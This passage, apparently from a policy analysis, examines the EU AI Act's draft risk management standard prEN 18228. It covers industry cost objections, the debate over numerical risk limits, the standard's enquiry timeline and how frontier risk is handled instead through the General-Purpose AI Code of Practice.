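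Handing the details to newer bodies also creates problems. Roberts and Ziosi note that companies had to agree on internet standards for their products to work together, whereas an AI model works without a safety standard. Companies therefore have less reason to write strict ones unless somebody makes them, which is partly why Roberts and Ziosi want to keep the traditional bodies involved. The Commission's request also limits how far JTC 21 can delegate. If a clause only refers the reader to another standard, JTC 21 can't claim that the clause covers the legal requirements the other standard deals with, so it would have to write some of the substance itself.

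### Cost and flexibility

Industry's main published objection is to detailed rules that apply to every sector. The German digital industry association Bitkom, which has more than 2,200 member companies, argues in *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024) that tolerance for faults naturally differs between medicine, cars and IT. Companies in some of these sectors already follow detailed risk management standards. Bitkom fears that a rigid standard for all sectors would contradict these and force companies to make costly changes that don't improve safety. It also thinks standards would be quicker to write if they were more general. In a follow-up, *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, Bitkom asks for standards to use existing industry practice wherever possible, for fewer standards projects and for 24 more months to comply.

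When the Act was still a proposal, Small Business Standards (SBS, 2021) argued that certification and conformity assessment for AI would duplicate what small firms already had to do for cybersecurity, and so hamper innovation. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI site, adds that standards drafted mainly by large multinationals may suit established companies best. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations and found concern about significant annual costs. They counted about 35 planned AI standards at roughly €100 to €300 each, so buying them all would cost about €3,500 to €10,500, before any compliance work.

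The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to consider small firms' costs, so these complaints deserve some consideration. But none of them is specifically about prEN 18228, and most of the costs would arise with or without numerical limits. Vague rules are expensive too. Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* (2025) cites the association's own finding that 69% of German companies need help dealing with the Act.

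Kilian and colleagues prefer thresholds for some of the high-risk requirements. A standard that states the result to achieve lets a company find the cheapest way to achieve it, while one that prescribes methods can stifle innovation. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and might gain from such standards, but the reasoning holds for any target a company can measure. It fails if measuring the result costs more than following a prescribed method.

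The cost depends heavily on who works out the number. A small firm could test its product against a published limit fairly cheaply if the limit suited the product and a reliable test existed. If the firm had to derive and defend its own probability of harm, it might need something like the weeks-long expert study that SaferAI ran for a single attack scenario. Requiring every provider to produce its own number avoids imposing one limit on all sectors, but could be the most expensive option for small firms. Sector profiles would spread that cost, since one group of experts could do the work for many companies.

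The Commission could also set limits itself, through common specifications. Pouget and Zuhdi recommend them for risks to rights, and note that the Commission has already used them to set test thresholds for HIV diagnostics. Bitkom considers common specifications an unnecessary burden and wants the EU to remove them from the AI Act. That would remove one way for a public authority, rather than a private committee or the provider, to set a limit.

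### Two remaining disagreements

The first question is whether frontier risk belongs in this standard. A provider must deal with dangers a general-purpose model creates inside its high-risk system. The dispute is over large-scale harms the model could cause elsewhere. Including them would make thousands of providers assess dangers they cannot observe or control, but leaving them out is safe only if the rules for model makers deal with them properly.

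The second question is whether a standard should set risk limits itself or only require providers to set them. Bisconti and Galisai would have standards set limits for each sector, while Gornet and Maxwell would not let a standard set any for fundamental rights. Under SaferAI's framework, companies' own limits would apply only until regulators set them. If prEN 18228 leaves the choice to providers, a company could follow the required process, set a lax limit and still claim the presumption of conformity.

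## What the drafts say, and where frontier risk is handled instead

The German standards body, DIN, dates its project on CEN-CENELEC's risk management standard to April 2024. In June 2025, JTC 21 held internal ballots on the draft, prEN 18228, and on its sister standard on quality management, prEN 18286. Both drafts drew many comments, which the experts then worked through, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The experts finished the risk management text in December and sent it to the Commission. When ETUC reported this in February 2026, a revised scope was still awaiting approval. The enquiry began on 7 May.

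### The enquiry and the new deadlines

Public sources give different closing dates for the enquiry. The Swedish body SIS (2026) took comments until 1 July and the Finnish body SFS (2026) until 9 July. An ETUC item in CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gives the end of July, while DIN lists a period from 11 September to 11 November.

These dates are probably compatible. A national body stops taking comments before it has to vote because it needs time to agree its position. According to adamleonsmith's post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, countries had 12 weeks to vote on the quality management draft. Twelve weeks from 7 May is 30 July, which fits ETUC's date. DIN first sold CEN-CENELEC's draft in English only, then withdrew that edition and issued one in German and English on 11 September, the day its listed comment period began. So the later period was probably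 for the German edition, and the European enquiry probably closed at the end of July.

The public catalogues don't show whether prEN 18228 passed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, listed every requested standard except the one on quality management as still in development. By then the draft could have passed and been awaiting publication, or failed and gone back for revision. CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, but the draft's catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 March 2027.

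Under the exceptional measures that CEN-CENELEC adopted in October 2025, a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If prEN 18228 passed, a country that asked for numerical limits or for more on frontier risk may have to wait for a second edition. If it failed, the working group would have to consider such requests now. That would delay the standard but give SaferAI and everyone else another chance to change it.

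The draft quality management standard failed its enquiry, which closed in January 2026, on both the number of countries in favour and the count weighted by population. It drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. The editor prepared answers, and the group set aside five days in London in March for experts who wanted an answer reconsidered. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC announced in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that the text had passed. Digital Policy Alert dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, almost nine months after the enquiry closed. At the same pace, a risk management draft that failed at the end of July 2026 would reach the Official Journal in about April 2027.

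That would still be in time for the law. In May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. According to European Parliament Research, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

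### Limits on risk in the May 2026 draft

The free preview of CEN-CENELEC's 71-page draft ends partway through the definitions. After that, only the clause and annex headings are free to read. DIN sells the full text, starting at €173.40.

The rule that providers set their own criteria, while the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels", comes from the draft's scope, which is in the free part. Wording close to this rule existed before the dispute about AI. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, has almost the same sentence in its scope, with "manufacturers" instead of "providers". The draft also takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971 and arranges its main clauses in a similar order. JTC 21 seems to have adapted an established product-safety standard, so the sentence is not evidence that the committee considered and rejected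 a proposal from SaferAI.

Judging by its headings, the draft appears to follow the same steps as ISO 14971, under which a manufacturer compares each estimated risk with its criteria, reduces the risks that fail, and then judges all the remaining risk together. Clause 4.2.2 concerns the provider's policy for establishing its criteria for acceptable risk. Clause 4.4 covers those criteria in about four pages, with one process for residual risk and another for overall residual risk. Clause 7 is about evaluating risks, clause 9 about controlling them, and clause 10 about evaluating the overall residual risk.

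The last step matters because each hazard can be acceptable on its own while the system as a whole is too dangerous. Suppose a provider accepts any hazard with less than a 0.2% chance per year of causing a serious injury, and its system has ten independent hazards at 0.1% each. Every hazard is acceptable, but the chance of at least one serious injury is about 1% per year. SaferAI's framework defines risk tolerance as a total for the same reason, but its total covers AI systems in general, while clause 10 covers one system at a time.

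The headings don't show whether clause 4.4 requires a number, and a criterion can be objective without one. A provider of exam-marking software might decide that no more than one paper in 1,000 may receive a grade that is too low, or that a teacher must check every paper close to a grade boundary. An auditor could verify either, but only the first limits how often harm occurs. Annex D, on objective evidence for the criteria, may contain more detail on what counts. It is about a page long and "informative", meaning it contains guidance but no requirements.

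The draft's definitions allow numbers but don't require them. The draft defines risk as the Commission asked, but a note adds that the definition of severity "does not imply numerical measure". JTC 21 added this note to a definition from an ISO/IEC guide, as the draft indicates. A provider could still describe a harm in words, such as "death of a patient", and set a maximum probability for it, as Campos and colleagues suggest. But a provider could also call the severity "high" and the probability "low", as SaferAI fears.

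Clause 8, on testing, could also introduce numbers, because Article 9 requires tests against "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. But these thresholds may be limits on performance, such as a maximum error rate, and a provider would need a further argument to infer a probability of injury from an error rate.

SaferAI and the draft are closer on whose tolerance should count. The draft defines acceptable risk as what people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", much as Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance. This wording also comes from an older document, an ISO/IEC guide to writing safety standards. The provider still has to work out what society accepts. A note in the draft describes consultation as useful when defining the criteria. Another definition covers "proxies", such as campaign groups and independent experts, who can speak for the people affected.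 Notes to definitions don't bind providers, so a duty to consult would have to come from the clauses.

The draft gives separate guidance on fundamental rights in Annex C, where a section of about three pages covers how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. The definitions distinguish absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. This partly answers the objection that a numerical limit would allow discrimination, since a provider would first have to check whether the law permits the interference.

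### Frontier risk in the May 2026 draft

The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights associated with an AI system, and none of its headings mentions general-purpose models. Several frontier risks would still count as harm under its definitions. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen, the victims' injuries would be harm to "groups of persons". Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts when it can injure people or interfere with their rights, so an attack that cut off a hospital's electricity would count.

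It is less clear whether the draft covers purely financial damage. SaferAI's best-known example of a limit concerns cyberattacks that cause economic damage on the scale of $500 million. To count such a loss under the draft, a provider would have to connect it to somebody's health or rights. It might do so through the right to property, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, and according to a note, interference with rights can be economic. But a provider that wanted to leave the loss out could argue that nobody was injured.

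The draft's definition of "provider" includes companies that develop general-purpose models, but this is weak support for SaferAI's position because JTC 21 copied the definition from the AI Act, which needs it for other chapters. According to the introduction, the standard is primarily for providers of AI systems, and the scope also refers to organisations that provide them. The scope of EN 18286 is more explicit, since it is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems. The scope of prEN 18228 doesn't mention high-risk systems, so a frontier developer could choose to follow the standard. However, the Commission's request doesn't extend to Article 55, and following the standard would bring no presumption of conformity with the duties there.

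The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is more relevant to frontier risk. It comes from the Act, but JTC 21 added a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". For example, a company might sell schools a grading system built on a general-purpose model, with a chat window where students can ask about their results. If a student could foreseeably use the window to get help with hacking, the company could not dismiss this risk merely because the misuse was intentional. A hiring tool that only produces a ranked list does not give its users that opportunity. The draft can therefore cover a frontier risk when a high-risk system exposes the model's abilities to its users, but not when somebody uses the same model through an unrelated product.

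SaferAI also wants developers to manage risk before and during training. The draft applies from a system's conception to its retirement, so a company that trained its own model for a high-risk system would have to start managing risk before training, but a company that bought the model would not control how it was trained.

How much a provider must do also depends on the "state of the art", which the draft requires it to take into account. JTC 21 added the Commission's proviso that the state of the art need not include experimental research, so a small provider could reasonably decline to run anything like SaferAI's study of cyberattacks. If such methods became accepted practice, providers would have to take them into account without any change to the text.

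An earlier version of the scope, which ETUC was still quoting in February 2026, mentioned possible effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". It also covered methods for determining whether a set of measures could achieve an acceptable level of risk. The May version omits both passages and excludes risks that organisations themselves face. The Slovenian summary in one public catalogue still follows the old wording.

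This change may have narrowed the standard, though probably not by much. Like the new scope, the old one was about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It mentioned markets and society only as places where those risks might have effects, and it didn't mention general-purpose models either. The definitions still partly cover effects on society, since they allow that interference with rights can be "societal". Losing the promise of methods may matter more to SaferAI, because a standard that explained how to show that safeguards were sufficient would have been closer to SaferAI's own framework. ETUC doesn't explain why the committee revised the scope.

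Annex A gives about five pages of examples of hazards and the harms they lead to. These could show how far the drafters had frontier risk in mind, but the free preview doesn't include them. The annex is informative, meaning it sets no requirements, so even if it includes help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, a provider could decide that an example didn't apply to its product. Portail Qualité also lists a separate JTC 21 checklist for AI risk management as a technical report under development.

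Buying the full draft would show what Annex A and clause 4.4 contain, but not who asked for it. Corporate Europe Observatory requested minutes that might link a passage to the expert or country that proposed it. The European Ombudsman identifies these as the minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts prEN 18228. Without them, a clause that matches SaferAI's views could have come from someone else, and a clause could be missing because the group rejected SaferAI's proposal or because SaferAI never made one.

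### The Code of Practice

The EU deals with frontier risk mainly through the duties of model makers, which have applied since August 2025, and the Code of Practice that explains them. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, lists four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SaferAI works on nearly the same risks.

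The chapter resembles prEN 18228 on acceptable risk. It sets no maximum probability of harm. A company must set its own criteria, explain them and apply them with a safety margin. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures before going ahead, which can include not releasing the model. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words.

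SaferAI would recognise much of this, including the link between a model's abilities and a decision to stop. But tiers based on abilities are closer to capability thresholds than to a risk tolerance. Two companies could place a model in the same tier and accept very different chances of a disaster, because neither has to state the chance it accepts. SaferAI made the same criticism of the companies' own safety policies. Moving frontier risk out of prEN 18228 and into the Code does not by itself give SaferAI the numerical limits it wants.

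The resemblance is strongest in the Code's rules on who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In SaferAI's framework, the board, senior managers, chief risk officer and auditors have roughly these roles. The Code also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

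SaferAI took part in work on the Code, but that doesn't show these rules came from SaferAI. Independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The European Commission's report also traces the measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries, where SaferAI found its own model.

The Code also has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. The Commission presents it as a comparable tool for complying with the Act, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

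### Gealy's international projects

James Gealy's two projects at ISO/IEC are closer to frontier risk than prEN 18228 is. He edits TS 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming language models. ISO and IEC use a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or experts can't yet agree on an international standard, so the format suits testing methods that change quickly. A shared way of running and reporting these tests would help with SaferAI's numerical approach, which starts from a model's test scores, but it wouldn't determine how much risk a given score represents.

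The other project, on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, was still a preliminary work item when Z/Yen described it in 2026. At that stage, experts explore a subject before the national bodies vote on whether to begin a standard, and the experts may never propose one. The project covers models as well as finished systems, so it could address the model developer's work before anyone builds a product.

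International documents can become European standards in different ways. JTC 21 has developed ISO/IEC 24970, on keeping logs of what AI systems do, in parallel with the international committee. ETUC expects this standard to support at least part of the AI Act's article on record-keeping if the Commission approves it. CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry on directly adopting ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, but they don't intend it to become a harmonised standard. They could adopt Gealy's documents directly too, without a request from the Commission. Companies could then use the documents as European standards, but wouldn't be presumed to have met their duties under Article 55 by doing so.
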